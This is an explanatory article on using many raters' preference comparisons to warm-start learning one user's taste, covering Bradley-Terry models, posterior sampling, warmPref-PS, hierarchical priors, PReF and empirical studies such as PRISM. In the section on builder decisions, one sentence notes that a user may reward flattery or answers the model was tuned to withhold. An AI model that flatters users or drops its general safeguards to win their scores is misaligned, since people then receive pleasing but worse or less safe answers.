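# Using Preference Data from Many Raters to Warm-Start Learning from One User's Feedback

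## Learning from many raters first and from one user afterwards

Developers usually adjust models that generate text or images to human taste using judgments from many people, so the results suit those people on average. Personalisation adjusts the model to one person, using that person's reactions. Because one person can react to only a limited number of outputs, much of the work on personalisation concerns the warm start, in which the system begins with a belief or a model learned from earlier people's data and then corrects it using the new user's reactions.

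A user who asks the image generator Midjourney for "a cat in a field of poppies" doesn't specify the light, the medium or the size of the cat. Before personalisation, Midjourney's algorithms filled such gaps with preferences that generally reflected those of its whole community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. The new feature let users shift these defaults by choosing between pairs of images and "liking" images, and the first test version required at least 200 such ratings. In *Profiles and Moodboards*, Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 and told users to expect a fairly stable profile by 200, with some improvement still to come at 2,000. For Version 7, The Decoder reported that users had to pick from 200 random pairs before they could use the model. A separate setting, which runs from 0 to 1000, controls how strongly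 the profile affects the picture, according to Midjourney's documentation page *Personalization*. Midjourney did not describe the learning algorithm in these announcements, so the product illustrates the problem but not a particular solution.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Preference fine-tuning starts with comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons from many raters are easier to combine than scores. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data*, point out that raters calibrate their scores differently. One person may give an output a 7 and another may give it a 5, though both agree about which of two outputs is better. These differences between raters don't matter when only one person gives the scores, and a score generally carries more information than a choice.

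Next, the developers fit a reward model, a function that scores each output in line with the raters' choices. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a common method. It takes a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, replaces the last layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusts the weights until the outputs that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. The developers then train the generator. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty of strength τ that pulls the generator back towards the model it started from, called the reference model. In personalisation, the reference model is the generally aligned model.

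This takes a lot of data. The same 2024 work trained a preference model on about 700,000 pairs from seven public collections. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need over 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark for personalisation methods, consider it impractical to gather that much data from every user, or to store a separate copy of the model, or even a small set of add-on weights, for each user. They also note that there are far too many possible responses to explore with one person. Research volunteers do not supply much more data than customers do. The participants in PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbots, held only a handful of conversations each.

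The raters' data and the user's data differ in how they are collected as well as in amount. The raters' comparisons form an offline preference dataset, which was collected before the user arrived and which the system cannot add to. Learning from the user is online, so the system chooses an output, receives the user's feedback and updates before choosing again. This lets it try the outputs it is still uncertain about, but the user has to look at each one and may dislike it.

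### Three pictures and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose the generator can offer three pictures of the cat, each described by two features, how photographic it is and how strong its colours are. A preference vector holds one weight per feature, and a picture's score is the sum of each feature times its weight. Let the vector behind the raters' comparisons be ϑ = (2, 1) and the user's be θ = (1, 2), so that the raters care more about how photographic a picture is and the user more about how strong its colours are.

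| Picture | Realism | Colour | Score under the raters' ϑ | Score under the user's θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Tinted photograph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Watercolour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such scores into probabilities of choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from hidden strengths: item i has a strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score allows the scores to take any value. Agnihotri and colleagues add a parameter β for the raters' consistency, meaning how reliably they choose the output that they score higher:

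P(a rater prefers a to b) = exp(β⟨a, ϑ⟩) / [exp(β⟨a, ϑ⟩) + exp(β⟨b, ϑ⟩)]

Here a and b are the feature vectors of two outputs, and ⟨a, ϑ⟩ is the score of a. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential shows that the probability depends on the scores only through their difference. The photograph scores 0.7 higher than the watercolour, so with β = 1 a rater picks the photograph with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 67%. The probability is 97% with β = 5 and 50% with β = 0.

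Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by estimating reward gaps from choices. If 67 of 100 raters chose the photograph, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap (with β = 1) is about 0.7, because that gap makes the observed choices most probable. The comparisons cannot show whether the raters love or loathe all three pictures. They also cannot separate β from the size of ϑ, since doubling either has the same effect on every choice probability.

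### Learning from the user's scores

When the user arrives, the system has to learn that they prefer the watercolour. This is a bandit problem, in which the system repeatedly chooses among options (called "arms") and learns their rewards only by trying them. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option in every round. The watercolour is worth 2.0 to this user, so each showing of the photograph adds 0.7 to the regret and each showing of the tinted photograph adds 0.5. A system that always showed the photograph, the raters' favourite, would reach a regret of 70 after 100 rounds.

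Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about θ as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before updating on a given set of data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. As a simple example, suppose the user's vector can only be (2, 1), like the raters', or (1, 2), and the raters' comparisons give (2, 1) a probability of 80%.

Posterior sampling, which many papers call Thompson sampling, draws one vector at random from the current belief, treats it as true, and shows the output that scores best under it. So in the first round the system shows the photograph with probability 80% and the watercolour with probability 20%. Suppose it shows the photograph and the user scores it 1.2. The expected score was 2.0 under (2, 1) and 1.3 under (1, 2). If scores scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 1.2 is about 3.5 times as probable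 under (1, 2), and Bayes' rule raises the probability of that vector from 20% to 47%. A second score of 1.2 for the photograph raises it to 76%, after which the system mostly shows the watercolour.

The method needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because it sometimes picks a vector that still has a fair probability, and the user's next score tests it. Agnihotri and colleagues begin with a Gaussian distribution over all possible vectors instead of the two vectors used here, but the loop is the same.

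### The setting

Their full setting has K possible outputs, each a feature vector with d entries. Before the user arrives there are N comparisons. The two outputs in each are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the raters choose between them by the Bradley-Terry rule with ϑ and β. Then one user scores one output per round, for T rounds. If the system shows output A_t in round t, the score is

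R_t = ⟨A_t, θ⟩ + η_t

where η_t is Gaussian noise. What connects the raters to the user is an assumption about their vectors:

ϑ ~ N(θ, I/λ²)

Each entry of the raters' vector scatters around the matching entry of the user's with standard deviation 1/λ. λ measures how close the raters are to the user, so the raters' vector predicts the user's well when λ is large. In the cat example the vectors differ by 1 in each entry, which is unremarkable if λ = 1. If the system assumed λ = 10, each gap would be ten standard deviations, and the system would treat such a user as almost impossible. The system aims for low Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over possible users, possible rater datasets and the system's own random draws.

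Agnihotri and colleagues first introduce λ as the knowledge of a rater trying to estimate the true reward. For personalisation, they also interpret it as how far one user agrees with the general population. The formulas are the same under both interpretations, but a gap between ϑ and θ is the rater's error only when λ measures knowledge.

The setting gives all the raters one ϑ, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that their practical algorithm extends to several experts, each with a separate λ and β. If half the people in a pool always choose the photograph over the watercolour and half always choose the watercolour, the pool produces the same 50% as a pool of coin-tossers, and a model with a single ϑ cannot represent the difference. The setting also has fixed outputs and no prompt, whereas a chatbot writes new answers to every question. Agnihotri and colleagues leave such contexts to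 later work.

### Comparisons from the user, and stand-ins for the user

A system can also learn from a user's choices between answers instead of scores. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), each user asks a short series of questions (24 in the tutoring benchmark), sees two answers to each and picks one. The system starts with no preference data and builds its prior from the sessions of earlier users. Because the user sees two answers, the regret in each round is twice the value of the best answer minus the values of the two shown. In the example with the three pictures, even a system with the exact value of θ would have to show a second picture beside the watercolour. The best available choice is the tinted photograph, which adds 0.5 to the regret in every round.

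Scoring one output at a time avoids that drawback. But Agnihotri and colleagues describe absolute scores as subjective and noisy, so it is unclear whether a system learns more from scores or comparisons per minute of the user's time. They also sketch a variant in which the system can request a comparison between its two leading outputs, but for simplicity the answer comes from the rater who produced the offline data, not from a new user. Commercial products use both kinds of question. Midjourney asked people who tried Version 8 to mark single images as liked or not liked, which is in effect a two-value score, but it wanted those marks to improve the model as a whole.

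Researchers often use an automatic reward model in place of a real user. Zollo and colleagues build simulated users out of ten existing reward models. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the ten models' scores, with weights that differ between users. A simulated user can score eight answers to each of 10,402 prompts, which no person will do, so experimenters must limit the feedback themselves if they want it to be scarce. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users depict human behaviour faithfully.

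Puech and colleagues also simulate their users, with a language model that reads a description of a student and chooses on that student's behalf. They checked the model against two of the authors on 204 comparisons. It agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. That is respectable, but the authors were judging what a described student would like, so the check did not compare the model's choices with anyone's own reported preferences.

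### Earlier work

Recommender systems face the same difficulty, known as the cold-start problem. *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users* (Zhou and Brunskill, 2016) describes two unsatisfactory approaches. A service can fit one model to all its earlier users, but a newcomer about whom it knows little then gets recommendations for the average user. Or it can learn each newcomer's taste from scratch, but some will give up before the recommendations become good. The paper instead assumes that every user belongs to one of a limited number of hidden types. Its algorithm learns a preference vector for each type from earlier users' rewards, rather than from comparisons, and then learns which type's recommendations to follow for each newcomer. If the assumption holds, a few reactions from a newcomer can improve the recommendations a lot, because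 the algorithm only has to identify a type, not learn a whole vector.

A separate literature studied bandits with historical data. According to *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020), Shivaswamy and Joachims showed in 2012 that a logarithmic amount of history can reduce regret from logarithmic growth to a constant. The 2020 paper also notes that if the history contains many trials of the best option and none of a bad one, a standard algorithm may at first spend many rounds on the bad option because nobody has tried it.

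The history in this literature also usually consists of rewards. *Artificial Replay* (2022), for instance, defines it as a list of past actions with the reward for each. *Optimal Exploitation of Clustering and History Information in Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) explicitly assumes that historical and online rewards come from the same distribution. Personalisation breaks this assumption because other people's judgments reflect their own tastes.

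Agnihotri and colleagues combined these elements in 2024, using comparisons as the offline data and scores as the online feedback, with λ explicitly accounting for differences between the people who gave the comparisons and those who gave the scores. They present their algorithm, warmPref-PS, as the first online learner to use offline preference data naturally and effectively, and they name quickly personalising a generally aligned model as one application. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the algorithm. The related *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) uses comparisons both offline and online, for users with distinct preference vectors.

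### What a builder has to decide

The first step in building such a system is to check whether the raters' data can help. If people's tastes in the relevant outputs hardly overlap, a warm start mostly adds false confidence. If the data look useful, the builder can fit one pooled model to all the raters, which gives every user the same predictions, or can also learn how the raters differed, as Zhou and Brunskill did with their types.

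Once the user arrives, the system needs a rule for choosing between a picture they will probably like and one whose score would reveal more about their taste. It also needs protection against negative transfer, which occurs when the system performs worse with the raters' data than without it. For example, a user who loves watercolours might be shown ten rounds of photographs because the raters preferred photographs.

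The builder also has to choose how to match the output to the user's learned preferences. If the user prefers watercolours, the builder can provide more of them by selecting among finished candidates, changing the prompt or changing the model's weights. Finally, the builder has to decide which of the raters' judgments one user's scores can override. A taste in cat pictures is harmless, but a chatbot's user may also give the highest scores to flattery, or to an answer that the general tuning taught the model to withhold.

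## How much other people's preferences reveal about one user

A warm start can help in two ways. The raters' average taste may resemble the user's, so the system does well before the user has reacted to anything. The raters' data may also show how people differ, so the system needs only a few reactions to place the user among them. Only the second benefit justifies the effort of personalising. It requires that people differ in stable ways, that a few judgments reveal how one person differs, and that knowing this improves predictions over those of a good pooled model.

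Some of these conditions can hold when others don't. Someone may always have liked short answers from a chatbot, but if their scores depend mostly on what they asked that day, the system won't be able to detect the preference from twenty scores. Even if the system learns the preference correctly, it can't use it to rank two answers of the same length.

### Different emphasis or opposite taste

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examined these conditions on ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Higashi's model describes each item by eight numbers, which correspond to the features in the cat example, and each person by four. One neural network estimates a person's four numbers from some of their judgments, and other networks turn these into the weights that the person puts on the features. Higashi trained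 the model on some people and tested it on others, always predicting judgments that the model had not been given. The model's four versions differ in how freely people's weights may vary.

| Version | How people may differ | In the cat example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Not at all | Everyone has the raters' weights, (2, 1) |
| D1 | In the size of each weight but not its sign | A user with (1, 2) cares less about realism but still counts it in a picture's favour |
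| D2 | In size and sign | A user with (−1, 2) counts realism against a picture |
| D3 | As in D2, plus a separate adjustment for each item | A user has a soft spot for one picture that its features don't explain |

Higashi calls the differences in D1 same-sign reweighting. Everyone D1 can describe prefers the more photographic of two equally colourful pictures, though by different margins. The system can therefore learn from the raters which direction is better, and it needs the user's feedback only to learn how much that direction matters. D2 also allows reversal, where the user's weight on a feature has the opposite sign from the raters' average. For that user, more data from the same raters can make the system more confident in the wrong direction.

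If D2 predicts new people better than D1, some of them probably have reversed weights. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that nobody has reversed weights, because D1 can imitate a reversal by learning two copies of a feature with opposite signs. Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights from that rater's own ratings and compared their signs with the population's.

### Faces and artworks

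In one dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of the same 102 faces. Other people's average ratings correlated at 0.590 with a new person's own ratings, and D1 raised this to 0.622 using 20 of that person's ratings. The improvement looks small partly because the average already predicts many of the ratings well. Among pairs of faces that the population rated almost equally, D1 predicted the person's order 57% of the time, against 51% for the population model. D1 models only differences in emphasis, and allowing reversals as well added almost nothing. In another dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces. The average alone reached a correlation of 0.777 and D1 reached 0.778 after 500 ratings, so reweighting would barely improve a system serving those people.

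There was much more to learn about each person's taste in art. In a dataset called LAPIS, 553 people rated artworks from 0 to 100, and the average rating correlated at only 0.435 with a new person's ratings. D1 reached 0.523 after 20 ratings and 0.554 after 100, and D2 added another 0.011 and 0.021 respectively. People differed mostly along one direction, from abstract to figurative. The population leaned towards figurative works, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract ones. Raters' weights on this direction had a single peak, so the 28% were not a separate group. The population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution centred there would have 27% of its mass on the abstract side.

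Along the abstract–figurative direction, the standard deviation of individual weights was about 1.6 times the population's weight, so the average was a poor guide even to whether a rater preferred abstract or figurative art. Agnihotri and colleagues assume the same closeness to the population, λ, in every direction. But this direction accounted for 64% of the variation between the LAPIS raters, so a system with a single λ would probably underestimate the uncertainty about a user's taste for abstraction and overestimate it for the other directions.

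The 28% doesn't generalise to all art ratings. Higashi also analysed ratings of 2,345 of the same works by 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China. With 100 ratings per person, the gain of D1 over D0 was 0.028, compared with 0.123 in LAPIS. The share of raters whose weights as a whole pointed away from the population's, a stricter measure of reversal, was 3.1%, compared with 9.6% in LAPIS. LAPIS kept most of its gain when cut to 129 raters, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. Differences in culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale might explain it.

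Even so, data from each sample improved predictions for the other. A model trained on the smaller sample improved predictions for LAPIS raters by 0.085. A model trained on LAPIS improved predictions for the smaller sample by 0.043, more than a model trained on that sample itself (0.028). Raters' data can apparently show a system which differences to look for even if their tastes are spread quite differently from those of its users.

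One experiment compares the sources of information more directly. Participants arranged faces on a screen so that people with similar personalities were close together, and the model predicted the distances in unseen arrangements. The correlation was 0.295 with other people's data alone, 0.314 with the participant's own earlier arrangements alone, and 0.338 with D1, which uses both. Among 150 participants, using one other person's four numbers gave worse predictions on average than using the population (0.259 against 0.302), though it helped when the two people's numbers were close.

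In LAPIS, a person's four numbers predicted their taste for abstract art well but did not predict their age, sex or interest in art, so matching raters by age or sex is probably a poor way to find suitable ones. The smaller sample also rated fashion and landscapes. People with reversed weights for art were no more likely than others to have reversed weights for fashion or landscapes, so a builder can't label someone as generally atypical. These findings are exploratory, since Higashi formulated the four versions after analysing the first dataset and did not preregister the study.

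### What six conversations reveal

Pictures are a relatively easy case because people judge items from a common collection, whereas chatbot users write their own prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, whose participants sent each opening prompt to up to four models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The sample had 1,396 participants and 29,347 answers, about 21 per person.

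Of 12 features measured in each answer, such as length, formatting and refusal language, length had the strongest association with the scores. Its average weight was 0.23 on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's scores spread. This weight also varied most between people, with stable differences that had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants mark longer answers down when all else is equal. Four other features also showed stable differences between people after correction for multiple tests.

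Yet the estimates for individuals were almost useless. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into random halves, estimated the weights from each half, and found an average correlation of 0.02 between the two sets of estimates. They then simulated participants who truly differed by the estimated amounts, with histories as long as the real ones, and got split-half correlations between 0.006 and 0.044. So people can have stable differences even when their histories, a median of six conversations, reveal very little about how any one of them differs.

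Estimates of a person's weights are noisy because, for most features, the weight varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people, and each conversation supplied only three or four scores. The simulated correlation of 0.044 is for length, the easiest case, and implies that only about 4% of the variation in the half-history estimates reflected real differences between people. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how this share grows with more data. If the share is r for one batch of conversations, it is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k batches. With r = 0.044 and three conversations per batch, the share reaches one half at around 60 conversations per person. This figure is rough because it assumes that later conversations would be as informative as the first few.

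Higashi's model learned something useful about each person's taste in art from 20 ratings, about as many as a PRISM participant gave. But it had to estimate only four numbers per person, and it had already learned from other raters which differences to expect, as low-dimensional user models generally do. The art raters also didn't write their own prompts, so what they wanted from each item didn't depend on a prompt. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most.

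The gains in prediction for PRISM were correspondingly small. A pooled linear model put 65.8% of unseen pairs of answers in the same order as the participant. Chen and colleagues added personal information to it, including stated priorities, demographics and weights learned from the participant's other conversations. The best additions raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. Demographics lowered it by 0.55 points. The personal weights improved predictions of how high the scores would be but not of their order, which a system needs to pick the best of several answers.

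One of the best additions used what participants had written in their other conversations. People who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they scored later answers. Asking the user about a preference this concrete may be more efficient than inferring it from scores.

### More data from each person

Too few conversations may not be the whole explanation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 users who had supplied far more data, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They came from Community Alignment, a five-country collection of choices between chatbot answers. The paper's model splits a user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Deleting the deviations changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the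 noise. The deviations did not improve accuracy for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons either.

The same team also tested something close to a warm start. They fitted the shared part to 140 users, froze it, and then learned a deviation for each of 60 new users from 5 to 50 comparisons. With five comparisons, adding the deviation made predictions 1.2 points worse than the shared part alone, and with more comparisons it never improved on the shared part.

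Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on artificial personal preferences to check that it could detect them. In synthetic data, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices 40 points better than another user's weights did, whereas in the real data the difference was about zero. Adding an artificial preference signal to PRISM's answers raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with no more data per user. There was therefore enough data to detect a strong preference of that kind, but perhaps not a weak one. The method could also miss preferences that depend on features absent from its numerical description of the answers. That description came from an existing reward model, whose training on general preferences may have removed some of the information about what people disagree on.

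This experiment also shows why a strong pooled baseline is needed. The full model, with the personal deviations, beat the off-the-shelf reward model by 3.0 percentage points. All of that gain came from fitting the shared part to this population, but anyone who made only that comparison would have credited it to personalisation. LoRe, an earlier personalised reward model, scored 3.2 points below the off-the-shelf one. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of unseen ones. LoRe's developers had published higher accuracies, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures.

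### Individual fine-tuning, judged by the same people

Predicting old choices is only a proxy for giving people answers they prefer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later and had each talk to four unlabelled models. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had fine-tuned another on all participants' pooled PRISM judgments, and a third on the same judgments with a learned code for each individual. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

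After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the ordinary model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale. That gap was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each of the two first was not. The pooled model scored 4.33 points higher than the ordinary model, about three quarters of the individually tuned model's lead over the ordinary model.

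Changing tastes don't seem to explain the small gain, as 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about their wishes for an AI still held. Kirk and colleagues suggest that most users benefit from preferences they share. They also point out that a pooled model can personalise without knowing who the user is, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since length had more weight when prompts were longer or about controversial topics.

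It is hard to say how much of the 1.46 points came from the individual codes. The two fine-tuned models also had different training objectives, and no participant tried the individually tuned model with somebody else's code, which would have separated the two effects. Comparisons with the ordinary model are complicated by length, because both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and an extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of selection by 1.57. The individually tuned model still had a significant lead over the ordinary one after adjustment for length, which is some evidence that it had learned to do more than write long answers.

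In the same trial, even participants' own ratings did not perfectly predict their rankings: they ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. Simulated users did much worse. Given a participant's profile and actual conversations, GPT-4o identified their favourite model 40.1% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It also ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, the reverse of the participants' order. Such simulations cannot resolve a difference as small as the one between pooled and individual tuning.

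Reward models trained to assess personalised answers have a similar weakness. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), their rank correlation with human ratings was only about 0.3. The human annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, so another person's opinion of whether an answer suits the user is a poor substitute for the user's own.

### Users who don't fit the pattern

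A small average gain may hide users whom the population's data serve badly. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 2025 OpenAI models, including GPT-5, could infer the preferences of 1,000 fictional users from long chat histories. The preferences mostly came up indirectly, for instance in an email the user wanted to improve. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Guessing would score 25% in the multiple-choice version of the test.

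Jiang and colleagues interpret this as the models relying on what is typical of a population instead of on how the individual behaves. The models had no offline preference dataset about these users, so their assumptions must have come from general training. But a warm start could fail in the same way. GPT-5 generated the fictional users and checked which preferences counted as stereotypical, so the gap may be larger or smaller among real people.

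### A test to run before building

Before any user arrives, a builder can largely find out how much other people's preferences reveal about one user by treating some of the raters in the data as new users. This requires data that record who made each judgment, and Kirk and colleagues note that most early preference fine-tuning datasets lack stable identifiers for raters.

To compare a pooled model with a personalised one, the builder sets some raters aside and trains both models on the rest. The personalised model then receives a few judgments from each set-aside rater, no more than a real user would give, and both models predict the rater's remaining choices. Those choices should come from other conversations, so that neither model benefits from having seen nearly the same question. The pooled model must also exclude the set-aside raters' judgments. Higashi found that including a person's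 own ratings in the population average inflated its correlation by about 0.03, roughly the whole gain from 20 ratings of faces.

The pooled model should get as much tuning as the personalised one. It should take the prompt as input and be flexible enough to learn that people want different things from different requests. Two further comparisons are easy to add. Training a model only on the set-aside rater's own judgments shows whether the other raters' data help or cause negative transfer. Predicting each rater's choices with another rater's personal weights shows whether those weights contain anything personal, because accuracy should then drop noticeably after the swap.

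The builder should report results separately for raters far from the average. Suppose personalisation raises accuracy by 1 point for 90% of raters and lowers it by 8 points for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.1 point, which hides the large loss for the smaller group. The builder should also group raters using different judgments from the ones the models are tested on. Otherwise, a few odd choices would both put someone in the distant group and lower every model's measured accuracy for that person.

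If the pooled model does as well as the personalised model for both groups, the raters' data are still a good starting point, but learning from each user's scores is probably not worth the effort. Letting users set the answer length might help more. If the personalised model outperforms the pooled one only after 50 judgments and most users will give 20, the builder needs a better starting belief or more informative questions for most users to benefit.

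## Learning from the raters how users differ from one another

If the test on set-aside raters shows that personal weights improve predictions, the starting belief about a new user needs both the centre and the spread of the raters' tastes. The spread determines how quickly the user's own scores can outweigh the raters' data, and one natural extension of warmPref-PS badly misestimates it.

### A thousand raters and one user

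Agnihotri and colleagues sketch how warmPref-PS could handle M raters with separate vectors ϑ_1, …, ϑ_M. The algorithm looks for vectors that keep a total penalty small, and each rater adds two terms to it. One term penalises a poor fit to the rater's comparisons, and the other penalises distance between the rater and the user:

(λ_i²/2) ‖θ − ϑ_i‖²

The distance term follows from modelling each rater as the user plus an independent error, ϑ_i ~ N(θ, I/λ_i²). Suppose all the raters have the same λ and have made enough comparisons to reveal their vectors exactly. If the system knew little about the user beforehand, its belief about θ becomes a normal distribution around the raters' average. The precision of this belief, which is one divided by the variance, is the sum of the raters' contributions:

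precision = λ² + λ² + … + λ² = Mλ²

With 1,000 raters and λ = 2, the precision is 4,000 for each entry of θ, so the standard deviation is about 0.016. Suppose the raters average (2, 1), as in the cat example, and the user has (1, 2). Each of the user's entries is then 63 standard deviations from the raters' average.

The user's scores can hardly correct this. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system can show a picture whose score depends only on the weight for realism. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, each has a precision of 4. After n scores averaging 1, the estimated weight is (4,000 × 2 + 4n × 1) / (4,000 + 4n). Moving the estimate halfway from the raters' 2 to the user's 1 therefore takes 1,000 scores.

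A hierarchical prior treats the user as one more person from the raters' population. It has an unknown population mean m, and everyone scatters around it:

ϑ_i ~ N(m, I/λ²) and θ ~ N(m, I/λ²)

The raters' average locates m with a variance of 1/(Mλ²). The user's own deviation from m adds 1/λ², which no amount of data about other people can reduce. Therefore

variance of θ = 1/λ² + 1/(Mλ²), and precision = λ² × M/(M + 1)

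For 1,000 raters with λ = 2, the precision is 3.996, and even a million raters would not raise it above 4. The user with (1, 2) is now two standard deviations from the average in each entry, and a single score moves the estimate halfway.

The right model depends on what the raters were doing. If they were all estimating the same thing, such as how accurate a translation is, their errors cancel and 1,000 opinions justify great confidence. But raters who pick the pictures they like are expressing their own taste, not estimating that of somebody they have never met. When the system uses the same raters for two users, the independent-error model also places both users within a few hundredths of the same vector, which is absurd because the raters themselves differ from one another by far more.

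The original version of warmPref-PS, which uses one ϑ for the whole pool, avoids this mistake because the pool's comparisons add at most λ² to the precision of θ, however many there are. But λ has to come from another source, because a single vector contains no information about how raters differ.

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, object to pooling for the same reason: the average earlier user can be far from the current one. They also prove a theorem that supports treating a user's taste as a random draw. Roughly, if the order of a user's reactions carries no information, the user behaves as if a hidden taste had been drawn at random once and then stayed fixed. The theorem doesn't show that the raters' tastes came from the same distribution as the user's. A builder who collected comparisons from paid annotators but serves teenagers has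 to check that separately.

### What the raters must provide

The hierarchical prior becomes more useful when the system estimates a full covariance matrix Σ from the raters, so that θ ~ N(m, Σ). The matrix describes how much people's weights on each feature vary and how those weights vary together. Suppose raters who care less about realism tend to care more about colour, with a correlation of −0.8 and equal spreads. If the system then learns that a user's weight on realism is 1 instead of the average 2, its estimate of the user's colour weight rises from 1 to 1.8 before the user gives any feedback on colour.

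Estimating Σ requires at least two judgments from each rater and a record of who made them. With only one comparison each, raters split evenly between preferring photographs and preferring watercolours look the same as raters who choose at random. A second comparison distinguishes the two groups, because people with firm tastes mostly repeat their choice. However, the method doesn't need a precise estimate of any one rater's preferences, as Chen and colleagues' estimates for answer length showed.

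The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because there are so many features. Language models and reward models commonly represent an answer with thousands of features, and a covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Most methods therefore assume that people differ along only a few directions and use the raters' data to find them.

### Shared features with personal weights

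In PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a neural network gives each answer J scores, called base reward functions. A user's reward for answer a to prompt x is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, a) = θ_1 φ_1(x, a) + … + θ_J φ_J(x, a)

This is the preference vector from the cat example, except that the network learns the features from the raters. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the features learned from one dataset, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

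Offline, PReF fits the network and one weight vector per rater so that the Bradley-Terry model reproduces the raters' choices. This training is unstable, partly because the features and weights are multiplied together, so doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these become the starting values. A penalty on large weights then keeps the training stable.

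For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits only the J weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. In one experiment with 40 answers per user, using more than six base functions brought little improvement. The fit also penalizes large weights, which acts like a normal prior centred on zero, so PReF cannot predict which outputs the user prefers before the first answer. It learns from the raters how users differ but does not use their average weights, and it needed about five answers to outperform a pooled reward model. Centring the prior on the raters' mean would presumably remove most of that initial disadvantage.

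PReF chooses its questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Let δ = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) be the difference in features between two answers. After each question, the system updates a matrix

H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) δ_s δ_sᵀ + cI

where p_s is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer in question s, and c is the strength of the penalty. H adds up what the questions have revealed in each direction. A question whose answer is nearly certain adds little, because p_s(1 − p_s) is then close to zero. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(δᵀH⁻¹δ), and the system looks for the pair with the highest value.

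Suppose a user has answered four questions, each comparing two pictures that differed by 1 in realism and were equally colourful, and each time the user was about equally likely to choose either picture. With c = 0.1, the entry of H for realism is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, while the entry for colour is still 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.95 for another pair that differs only in realism and 3.16 for a pair that differs only in colour, so the next question should be about colour. PReF calculates the most uncertain direction and generates two responses on opposite sides of it, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a catalogue. With questions chosen this way, the system learned as much from 15 answers as from more than 40 answers to random questions, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues can cite a figure of 10 to 20 questions per user.

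Most of PReF's results come from simulated users. In the Attributes dataset, a language model played 84 users with two traits each, such as a preference for short responses. Another experiment used PRISM, but its participants had not judged the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgments until each prompt had 50. In this experiment, after five answers from the user, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time, as judged by a language model. Responses guided by instructions that the participants had written for themselves won 61.9% of the time.

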